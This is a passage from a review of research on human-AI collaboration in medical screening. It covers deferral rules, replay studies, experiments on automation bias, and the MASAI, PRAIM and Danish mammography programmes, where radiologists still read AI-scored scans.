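Systems 4 and 5, the two most accurate, gained specificity but lost a point or more of sensitivity. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten deferral bands and fitted them to the test cases. A rule fitted this way should do better than any rule a hospital could fit in practice, but it performed almost the same as the AI alone. For these two systems, changing the AI's cut-off would have achieved about as much as deferring cases to a radiologist.

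This test measured a lack of complementarity. When a rule has nothing to gain from deferral, it sends no cases to radiologists, so they read none of the cases the model gets wrong. But the result covers only rules that use the confidence score. The radiologists may have been right about some patients whom systems 4 and 5 got wrong, without the score showing which ones. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might have found them. Radiologists may also notice other lung diseases, which the tuberculosis systems do not look for and the test did not count.

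Some health services require radiologists to check the AI anyway. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that their analysis could make this quality assurance cheaper by identifying where radiologists are least likely to find AI errors, so that they could read other cases instead. However, a radiologist may find few errors either because the AI makes few or because she makes the same ones. In Dhaka, the researchers could count these shared errors because everyone had an Xpert test. A service could do something similar by testing a random sample of the people the AI cleared.

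A low advantage is also a poor guide to where checking is useful, because the advantage subtracts the radiologist's false alarms, which a third judge could correct. A service deciding where to place quality-assurance readers should instead look at how often those readers flag diseased patients whom the model clears, which CoDoC already estimates as a curve.

### Clearing scans and adding a safety net

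Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a similar system called decision referral, which the Berlin company Vara had developed. It has two cut-offs, which the researchers chose by threshold search. The AI clears scans below the lower one as normal, and scans above the upper one trigger a "safety net", a warning that the scan looks suspicious. A radiologist judges the scans in between without seeing the AI's result.

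The researchers used nearly 1.2 million mammography exams from eight sites in the German screening programme. The results below come from two sites whose scans they did not use to build the system.

| | Normal scans cleared, as a share of all scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI deciding every scan | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
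| Less clearing, few warnings | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| More clearing, few warnings | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| More clearing, many warnings | 73.8% | 90.6% | 92.9% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist when it decided every scan, but the two together were more accurate than either alone. The last three rows show the effects of clearing and warning separately. When the AI issued few warnings, raising the share of scans it cleared from 44.5% to 73.8% lowered sensitivity by 2.8 points, because it cleared cancers that radiologists had found. Issuing more warnings then raised sensitivity by 3.8 points, because the safety net caught cancers that one of the two original readers had missed. Overall sensitivity can therefore rise even when the AI clears more of the cancers that a radiologist would have caught.

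These sensitivities cover only cancers that screening had found. Leibig and colleagues left out interval cancers, so the original pair of readers had by definition found every cancer in the data. The results therefore do not count tumours that both readers overlooked, whether the safety net would have caught them or the system would have cleared them.

The simulation also left out the radiologist's ability to overrule the AI, which the proposed system would keep. In practice, she would receive a prefilled normal report for each cleared scan and could change it. The safety net would warn her only after she had rated a suspicious scan as normal or benign. The researchers had no record of how radiologists respond to such prompts, so they assumed that she would accept every prefilled report and every warning, including the wrong ones. Correcting the AI's mistakes could only improve the results,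 as they argue, but she might also reject some of its correct answers.

Leibig and colleagues simulated one reader using the system. In a programme with double reading, the other reader would still read every scan. Leibig and colleagues also suggest giving the system to both readers, which could save more than half of all the reading. But if both used the same AI with the same cut-offs, it would clear the same scans for both, and neither reader would check those scans, even if one contained a cancer.

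### What radiologists had found among the cleared scans

The CoDoC and decision-referral results are now several years old, and their developers have released newer versions of some of the AI systems. A later replay also followed more women, and it included interval cancers. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial version of Vara's system on exams from ten Norwegian breast centres. Two radiologists had read each exam between 2004 and 2021. The researchers counted the cancers that the AI would have cleared at different settings:

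| Exams cleared | Screen-detected cancers cleared | Interval cancers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

Clearing the first half of the exams would have meant missing 21 cancers that the radiologists had found. Increasing the share of exams cleared from 80% to 90% would have meant missing another 223.

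At the 70% setting, the 107 screen-detected cancers directly measure what human reading had contributed on the cleared exams. Radiologists had found about one cancer for every 6,700 of these exams, compared with one for every 170 in the programme as a whole, so the detection rate in the cleared group was about one-fortieth of the overall rate. But the cancers were not trivial, since 91 of the 107 were invasive.

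In 12 of the 107 cases, both radiologists had independently given the scan at least 3 out of 5, meaning intermediate suspicion or higher, while the AI placed it among the 70% least suspicious. These are confident errors that experts would not see under selective routing. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the AI should most likely have given these cases a higher score. The signal was much weaker in another 40 cases, which one radiologist had rated negative and the other probably benign.

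The cleared group also contained 625 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening either. The radiologists had caught about 15% of the 732 cancers in the group, and an audit by similar readers could find roughly the same share. A random sample of 3,000 cleared exams would include about three women with cancer, and it would take two such audits, on average, to find one of them. The 15% understates the radiologists' skill, because some of the interval cancers had probably not yet become visible.

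The safety net might make up for some of the lost cancers. The 1% of exams with the highest scores included 147 interval cancers, 96 of which neither radiologist had marked for discussion. If a warning had led to a diagnosis in all 96, the gain would have nearly matched the 107 lost. But a warning does not guarantee a diagnosis. Radiologists had already discussed the other 51 at a consensus meeting, and had recalled 21 of those women for further tests without finding the cancer. The researchers also did not check whether the AI's high scores came from the part of the breast where the tumour later appeared.

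### The Norwegian tomosynthesis study

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Moshina and colleagues that used digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of images through the breast instead of a single flat one. Tomosynthesis can find more cancers than ordinary mammography but takes longer to read, so having AI clear scans would save more time. The researchers applied a commercial AI system to 30,724 exams from the Norwegian programme and simulated sending radiologists only the exams with higher scores. This would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers.

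The proportion missed is somewhat higher than the 1.8% that Hovda and colleagues found for a similar reduction. The studies used different types of image and different groups of women, and the tomosynthesis study was much smaller, so the difference does not show which AI is better.

In a companion study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. The AI had given 19 of the 46 a low-risk score of 1 to 7. In 12 of these 19, the radiologists saw nothing at the tumour site that warranted a recall. In six they saw only slight or non-specific signs, and in one they saw an obvious finding that the original readers had missed.

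On this evidence, a person reading the low-scoring exams would have had little chance of finding most of the interval cancers in them. Of the 17 exams with a score of 10, seven had an obvious finding that the original readers had missed. A second look at the high-scoring exams would therefore have had a better chance of preventing an interval cancer, although the AI did not always mark the right place. These proportions are imprecise because they are based on only 46 tumours.

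Norwegian researchers have followed these simulations with a trial in which radiologists still read every exam. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, the randomised trial of 150,000 women began in November 2024, with one radiologist reading exams that score 1 to 7 and two reading those that score 8 to 10. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, which put a design related to decision referral into practice in Germany.

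Another option is to shorten the reading instead of removing it. In *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence*, Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2025) simulated using AI to decide whether an exam needs a full tomosynthesis reading or only a faster look at a flat image computed from the same data. A radiologist could still notice an error on a low-scoring exam, though with less detail.

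### Readings made before deferral existed

All these replays assume that radiologists would have made the same decisions if an AI had already removed some of the cases. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues state this assumption and doubt it, because people find abnormalities more easily when abnormalities are common. Radiologists might therefore detect more cancers once the AI has removed most of the normal scans.

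The cases an AI keeps affect how common cancer is among those left for radiologists. In Hovda and colleagues' data, 5.9 of every 1,000 exams had a screen-detected cancer. If the AI cleared the 70% with the lowest scores, the rate in the remaining exams would rise to about 19 per 1,000. If it also decided the 3% with the highest scores, it would take most of the obvious cancers, and the rate in the exams left for radiologists would fall below 4 per 1,000. Radiologists would then be looking for cancers that were rarer and harder to recognise than in ordinary screening. Stored readings can't show how well they would do this, because the original radiologists read these exams mixed in with all the others.

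The readings also come from clinicians who worked without the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues note that many clinicians now use such systems as an aid, and that seeing the AI's advice can bias their decisions without their noticing. Even if the system hides the score, a radiologist who receives a deferred scan may infer that the case was not easy for the AI. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the CoDoC research purely theoretical for reasons like these, and say that developers still need to study how clinicians interact with the AI before hospitals use it.

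## Experiments on how people decide the cases handed to them

Researchers who replay stored cases assume that a clinician would decide a deferred case just as she did when no AI was involved. They can test this by asking people to decide cases that an AI has declined to answer. In one of the two main experiments of this kind, clinicians left out more of the treatments that patients needed. In the other, members of the public looking at wildlife photographs became more accurate.

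### Clinicians treating breathless patients

For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians who care for hospital patients in nine American states. Of these, 191 were physicians and 66 were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, heart failure, which is treated with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which is treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so every case required three decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

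The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers introduced an AI model that scored each condition from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely), and randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group of 125 saw every score. The other group of 134 worked with selective prediction, in which the model withholds its answer on some questions and leaves the decision to the human. When a score was hidden, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Clinicians made all the final decisions in both groups, so the model kept no cases to decide itself.

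To separate people's reactions from the quality of a deferral rule, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the model's 135 predictions, about 90% of which were wrong. A hospital could not select so well, because it would not know the diagnoses in advance. The results for these 28 predictions were:

| | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians who saw the scores | Clinicians who saw the deferral message |
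|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing wrong scores clearly did harm, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. Hiding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy in treatment. Accuracy was still 7 points lower than without AI, but that gap could be due to chance. With the scores hidden, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as without AI, but the share of needed treatments they left out was 42% instead of 31%, a statistically significant rise. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

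Diagnoses were less affected. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's prespecified main outcome, recovered almost completely. Clinicians missed more conditions, though the increase was not statistically significant, and wrongly diagnosed fewer. They now seemed to want stronger evidence before diagnosing a condition that the model had left blank.

The experiment also measured how well clinicians could correct the model. Without AI, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, compared with 76% elsewhere. The model's mistakes were therefore harder than average for people too, but clinicians working independently could still have corrected more than half of them. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) similarly reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays were less accurate on the cases an AI got wrong,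 even if they had not seen its answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, seeing the wrong score reduced clinicians' accuracy on the model's mistakes from 62% to 50%, so clinicians are a better check on a model if they decide before they see its answer.

### Why clinicians left out more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the model's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Before they could continue, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this, but they may not have kept it in mind while working through the cases.

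The figures for left-out treatments fit this explanation. When a patient had a condition and the model was wrong about it, the score was low, which amounted to advice against treating. Clinicians who saw these scores left out 41% of needed treatments, and those who saw only the deferral message left out 42%.

They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. The deferral message appeared beside scores for the other conditions, which may have drawn clinicians' attention to those conditions. A high score for heart failure may also have seemed to explain the patient's breathlessness, so clinicians stopped checking whether the patient also had pneumonia. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Training might correct a misunderstanding of the AI's silence, but if the visible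 scores are the problem, asking clinicians for their own diagnoses before showing any scores might work better.

Deferral may also have made clinicians hesitant. On a four-point difficulty scale, they rated the cases 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with all the scores and 1.27 with selective prediction. But this difference is small, and a clinician who finds a case difficult might equally treat more conditions to be safe.

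The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could also have contributed to the later omissions. When the model showed its predictions, which were mostly right, clinicians in the selective group left out slightly fewer needed treatments than at the start (11% instead of 15%). This makes a general decline in performance less likely, although good advice could have hidden one.

Experience with AI seemed to help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, treatment accuracy recovered fully, and omissions were only 2 points higher than without AI. Among the other 181, omissions were 13 points higher. Jabbour and colleagues think that experienced users may better understand a model's weaknesses. But these users were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically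 significant. The difference was also much smaller for diagnoses, where missed conditions rose by 5 points among experienced users and 8 among the others. Longer medical training did not prevent the omissions, which rose by about 10 points among both physicians and other clinicians.

### People looking for animals in photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether an animal was present. About seven in ten such photographs are empty, because heat or wind can set off the camera. Like CoDoC, the system deferred photographs whose scores fell within a middle band, which were about 1% of the total. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

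The researchers showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 under each of four conditions, which varied whether they knew that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. The two figures for people who saw the prediction follow from averages in the paper:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
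|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | About 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | About 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suspect that being told of the deferral led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They did not analyse how long people spent on each photograph, which might have supported this explanation.

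Showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its correct predictions could help fewer of them. When it was wrong, people were more divided, so its prediction could mislead more of them.

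The same overlap limits how well people could check the model. Without seeing its predictions, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than chance. All of these photographs were deferred, so the result doesn't show how often people would catch the model's confident mistakes.

### Why the two results can differ

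Jabbour and colleagues emphasise that their model withheld only part of its output. The clinicians still saw scores for other conditions, and both suggested explanations for the clinicians' omissions depend on the contrast between a visible score and a missing one. The wildlife task had only one question, so hiding the prediction left people with only the photograph.

The experiments also used different comparisons. The clinicians decided their first three cases before they knew about the AI. Bondi and colleagues' participants had all practised with the AI beforehand, and they saw photographs without a message alongside photographs with one. The gain of 3.5 points is therefore the effect of a message on people already working with an AI, but a replay requires knowing how those people would differ from people working without one.

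The tasks also differed in how much extra effort helped. A longer look at a photograph may reveal a distant animal, whereas a clinician who has read the whole case may gain little by reading it again. Professional habits could matter as well, since clinicians have learned how needless treatment can harm patients. Bondi and colleagues gave the same survey to two people who work with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, though their results differed in other ways. The researchers don't expect the pattern to hold for every task or level of expertise.

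The main wildlife results give only overall accuracy, which could have stayed the same or risen if people who knew about the deferral had missed more animals but raised fewer false alarms. The most worrying result in the clinician experiment came from counting the two kinds of error separately.

A system that defers whole mammograms is like the wildlife task in that it gives no answer on the cases it defers, but clinicians make the decisions. A chest X-ray system that answered for some of 14 possible findings and deferred the rest would be much closer to Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and could lead to the same omissions.

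### Dividing cases or sharing them

A hospital could have a radiologist decide every case with the AI's prediction in front of her, instead of dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with 227 radiologists and 324 past chest X-ray cases from Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists read X-rays with no other information, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read different patients' X-rays under each condition. Others read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, at least two weeks apart, so that the researchers could see how each radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed. Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital supplied the reference diagnoses.

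The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. High-confidence predictions that a condition was absent improved their accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own opinion were based partly on the same X-ray (the correlation neglect described earlier).

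The researchers then calculated how best to assign the X-rays, using a cost of $10 per reading. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees it. The argument for dividing cases therefore depends partly on radiologists' errors in combining the two, which training might reduce.

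The experiment also suggests that radiologists have information the AI's predictions miss, even on cases that a division would assign to the AI. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, even very low ones, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average when the condition was present. The AI alone was still more accurate than radiologists on the X-rays with the lowest predictions, so the best division leaves those to the AI and doesn't use the radiologists' information. Because other radiologists set the reference diagnoses, errors that radiologists share could make this information seem greater than it is.

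The calculated division uses decisions from radiologists who read every kind of case. No radiologist in this experiment worked under the division, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that such a division could change how difficult radiologists expect their cases to be.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did put people to work under a division, although the people were members of the public and the task was fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, gave a probability that each statement was true. A first round with 1,501 participants measured how accurate people were at each probability. The researchers used the results to choose five arrangements, and 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under every one. The main results,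 with the AI's own accuracy for comparison, were:

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| Divided, people don't see the probability | 74.7% |
| Divided, people see the probability | 74.9% |

In the division where people did not see the AI's probability, they judged only statements with a probability between about 0.4 and 0.7. This division was 2.4 points more accurate than sharing every statement and cut people's average time per statement by nearly two-thirds. Showing them the probability as well made no clear difference. The advantage of dividing over leaving everything to the AI was small and may not last. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best division would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly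 more accurate than the AI alone.

This experiment directly tested the replay assumption, and it held. People who judged every kind of statement without AI were right on about 64% of those in the middle range, and people who received only the middle range did about as well. But they also learned the correct answer after each statement, which would have helped them adjust, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years.

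### How the mix of cases changes a reader's threshold

In the fact-checking experiment, selection only slightly changed the share of true statements. About 65% of all statements were true, compared with 57% of those sent to people, who knew these proportions. In medicine, deferral can change the share of diseased cases several-fold. Under the prevalence effect, people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, and to raise more false alarms when they are common.

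Some of this adjustment is sensible, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a group where cancer is common. If a radiologist weighs the two kinds of error consistently, she should recall a woman when

P(appearance | cancer) / P(appearance | no cancer) ≥ (cost of a needless recall / cost of a missed cancer) × (number of healthy women / number of women with cancer)

The left side measures the strength of the evidence in the scan. If selection triples the number of women with cancer for each healthy woman, the evidence needed for a recall falls to a third.

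Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96% in ordinary screening, and that her impressions of healthy and cancerous scans follow two bell curves of equal width. If she adjusted fully to each of the mixes calculated earlier from the Norwegian replay of a million exams, her results would be:

| Cancers per 1,000 scans she reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
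| 5.9 (ordinary screening) | 75% | 96% |
| 19 (AI clears low scores) | 88% | 90% |
| 4 (AI also decides the highest scores) | 70% | 97% |

A replay would use the first row in all three situations, so it could underestimate how many cancers she finds under one deferral rule and overestimate it under another. Real changes could be smaller, because people may adjust only partly, and the scans left after selection are harder to tell apart than the calculation assumes. None of the experiments above measured the effect in radiologists.

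The prevalence effect could also weaken an audit of cleared scans, because cancer is very rare among them. An auditor who reads only these scans will soon expect to find nothing, and may then miss a tumour she would have noticed in ordinary work. A programme could reduce this risk by mixing the audit scans into a radiologist's usual list without marking them.

### What this means for a system's accuracy

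In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the system defers 200. Under the replay assumption, the expert gets 172.5 of these right, compared with 150 for the model. If deferral lowered her accuracy by 7 points, the gap in the clinicians' treatment decisions, the system would get 950.5 scans right instead of 964.5. If it raised her accuracy by 3.5 points, as in the wildlife task, the total would be 971.5. Both totals are higher than the 942 the model gets right when it decides every scan. Deferring these scans would reduce the total only if her accuracy fell by more than 11 points.

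Real systems may have a much smaller advantage to lose. In the British test of CoDoC, deferring some scans to double reading raised sensitivity by less than 1 percentage point over double reading alone. A small change in how radiologists read deferred scans could reverse that difference. A pilot also needs to count missed cancers and false alarms separately, because they do not matter equally.

Developers can correct part of this error once people are using the system. Each deferred case records an answer the expert gave under real conditions, and when the true outcome is known, developers can update their estimate of her accuracy. They could also collect such answers in a pilot before launch, then train the first deferral rule on answers from people who know they are receiving selected cases.

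A short pilot may still be a poor predictor of long-term behavior. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues decided six cases with the AI, in a survey that took about 20 minutes, and the wildlife task took 20 to 30 minutes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists for much longer as they used an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

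The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to examine them less carefully. Agreement rates alone don't show which. Later scans don't show who was right either. When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot, but treatment may have dissolved the clot or there may never have been one.

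Those radiologists were still reading scans that the AI classified as negative, and they disagreed with it on 3% of them. A radiologist who had read only deferred cases for months would have no such disagreements to learn from. She might know a lot about the cases where the model has low confidence, but she would have no experience of its high-confidence errors.

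## Screening programmes in which a radiologist still reads every mammogram

Some screening programmes use AI to decide how much attention a mammogram gets, but a radiologist still reads every scan and can overrule the AI. In the AITIC trial, no radiologist read the low-risk scans. Large programmes in Sweden, Germany and Denmark kept radiologists reading these scans, so their records show how often radiologists disagreed with a low score and how many cancers they found by doing so.

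### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial ran at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7%. Fewer than 1% of scans got no score because the software failed, and these had standard double reading.

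Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists knew each scan's score while reading it. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 to 10, but readers turned the marks on only after judging the scan. The top 1% of scans were flagged, and readers were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Readers could refer any scan they were unsure about to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

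| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Detection did not increase for invasive lobular cancer, a type that can look subtle on a mammogram. The AI group had 31 of these cancers and the other group had 40, though this difference could be due to chance.

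Some tumours found at screening would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous tumours. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The counts in the table come from Lund University.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers weighed the reading time saved against the cancers missed and decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the criterion for non-inferiority.

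The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women.

This result is for the whole arrangement, and the overall rate would look the same if radiologists had missed more cancers among the low-scoring scans but made up for it by finding more among the high-scoring ones. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's scans during the trial, so they could not compare one reader with two on scans with the same score.

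Screening programmes have started using AI without waiting for that comparison. Several Swedish regions have introduced AI-supported screening, according to Nordic Life Science. England launched a trial of it in November 2026, and CNA reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### The German study

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It used Vara's software in a design close to the decision referral that Leibig and colleagues had tested on stored cases, except that two radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged the scans it rated least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their case list before opening the scan.

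The safety net covered the most suspicious scans, about 1.5% of the total. If a radiologist called one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and she could change her answer or keep it. Because she gave her own opinion before seeing the AI's, this limits automation bias on suspicious scans, but on scans tagged normal she saw the AI's opinion first.

Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI or their usual software, so women were not randomly assigned to the AI group. A scan was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer. For 59% of the scans in that group, only one reader did.

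Some radiologists used the AI viewer to work quickly through the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because for much of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together, and because colleagues who used different viewers had trouble displaying each other's annotations at consensus conferences. As a result, the AI group contained more easy scans, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group.

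To deal with this, the researchers had to change their analysis plan and weight the scans so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had rated them normal. After this correction, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without.

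The correction changed the results substantially. Before it, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. The main result held up with other methods of adjustment, but it is still weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

### The Danish programme

The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI scores in routine screening since November 2021. One senior radiologist reads each low-scoring mammogram, and two read the others with AI support. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) reports that the cut-off for single reading was a score of 5 until May 2022 and 7 after that. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) explains that the programme counts the AI as the first reader of low-risk mammograms. If the radiologist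 disagrees with the AI, the case goes to a consensus list, and radiologists always make the final decision.

Lauritzen and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the year before the change with 58,246 screened in the year after. Detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings.

The typical gap since a woman's previous screen also grew by about five months between the two periods, which gave tumours more time to appear. The longer gap probably doesn't explain the whole increase in detection, because in Vejborg's figures detection rose from 0.64% to 0.96% among women with a gap of about 28 to 32 months. The fall in recalls is less impressive than it looks, because the recall rate just before AI was unusually high. In the screening round before that, it was 2.5%, about the same as with AI.

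A later analysis led by Lauritzen covered 270,974 women and included interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers. These are the same finding, since sensitivity and the interval cancer share add up to 100% in each period. Combined with the detection rates of 6.5 and 7.8 per 1,000, they imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods, so sensitivity rose because screening found more cancers.

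### How often radiologists overruled a low score

Each of these programmes recorded what happened when a radiologist recalled a woman whose scan the AI had rated as low or moderate risk. The MASAI figures below cover the AI group among the first 80,000 women. PRAIM's software also rated the control group's scans, although the radiologists who read those scans did not use the AI viewer.

| | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
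|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1–7, one reader | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,100 |
| MASAI, scores 8–9, one reader with AI marks | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 210 |
| Denmark, low scores, one reader | 53,438 | 215 | 14 | 3,800 |
| PRAIM, tagged normal, AI group, two readers | 154,891 | 1,905 | 20 | 7,700 |
| PRAIM, rated normal, control group, two readers | 107,164 | 1,162 | 25 | 4,300 |

The remaining readers overruled the AI on 0.4% to 1.2% of the scans it had rated as low risk, and they were usually wrong to suspect cancer. Finding one cancer took 15 recalls in Denmark, 43 in MASAI and 95 in PRAIM's AI group. There would have been more recalls per cancer found without consensus meetings, which act as the third judge described earlier. In PRAIM's AI group, 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal went to a consensus conference, which dismissed about three-quarters of them.

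The yield also depends on the score a programme uses to separate low-risk scans from the rest. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer takes about 100 hours of reading among scans scored 1 to 7 in MASAI, but about four hours among those scored 8 or 9. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an American setting in which 64% of scans in women without previous breast surgery or biopsy clips fell in the low-risk category. Radiologists there found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 low-risk scans.

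Some of the radiologists' successes came from information that the AI lacked. Vejborg reports that all 14 Danish cancers were new or had changed since the previous examination. The radiologists could compare the new images with the old ones, which the AI did not have. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among examinations with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms that the women had reported, such as a lump.

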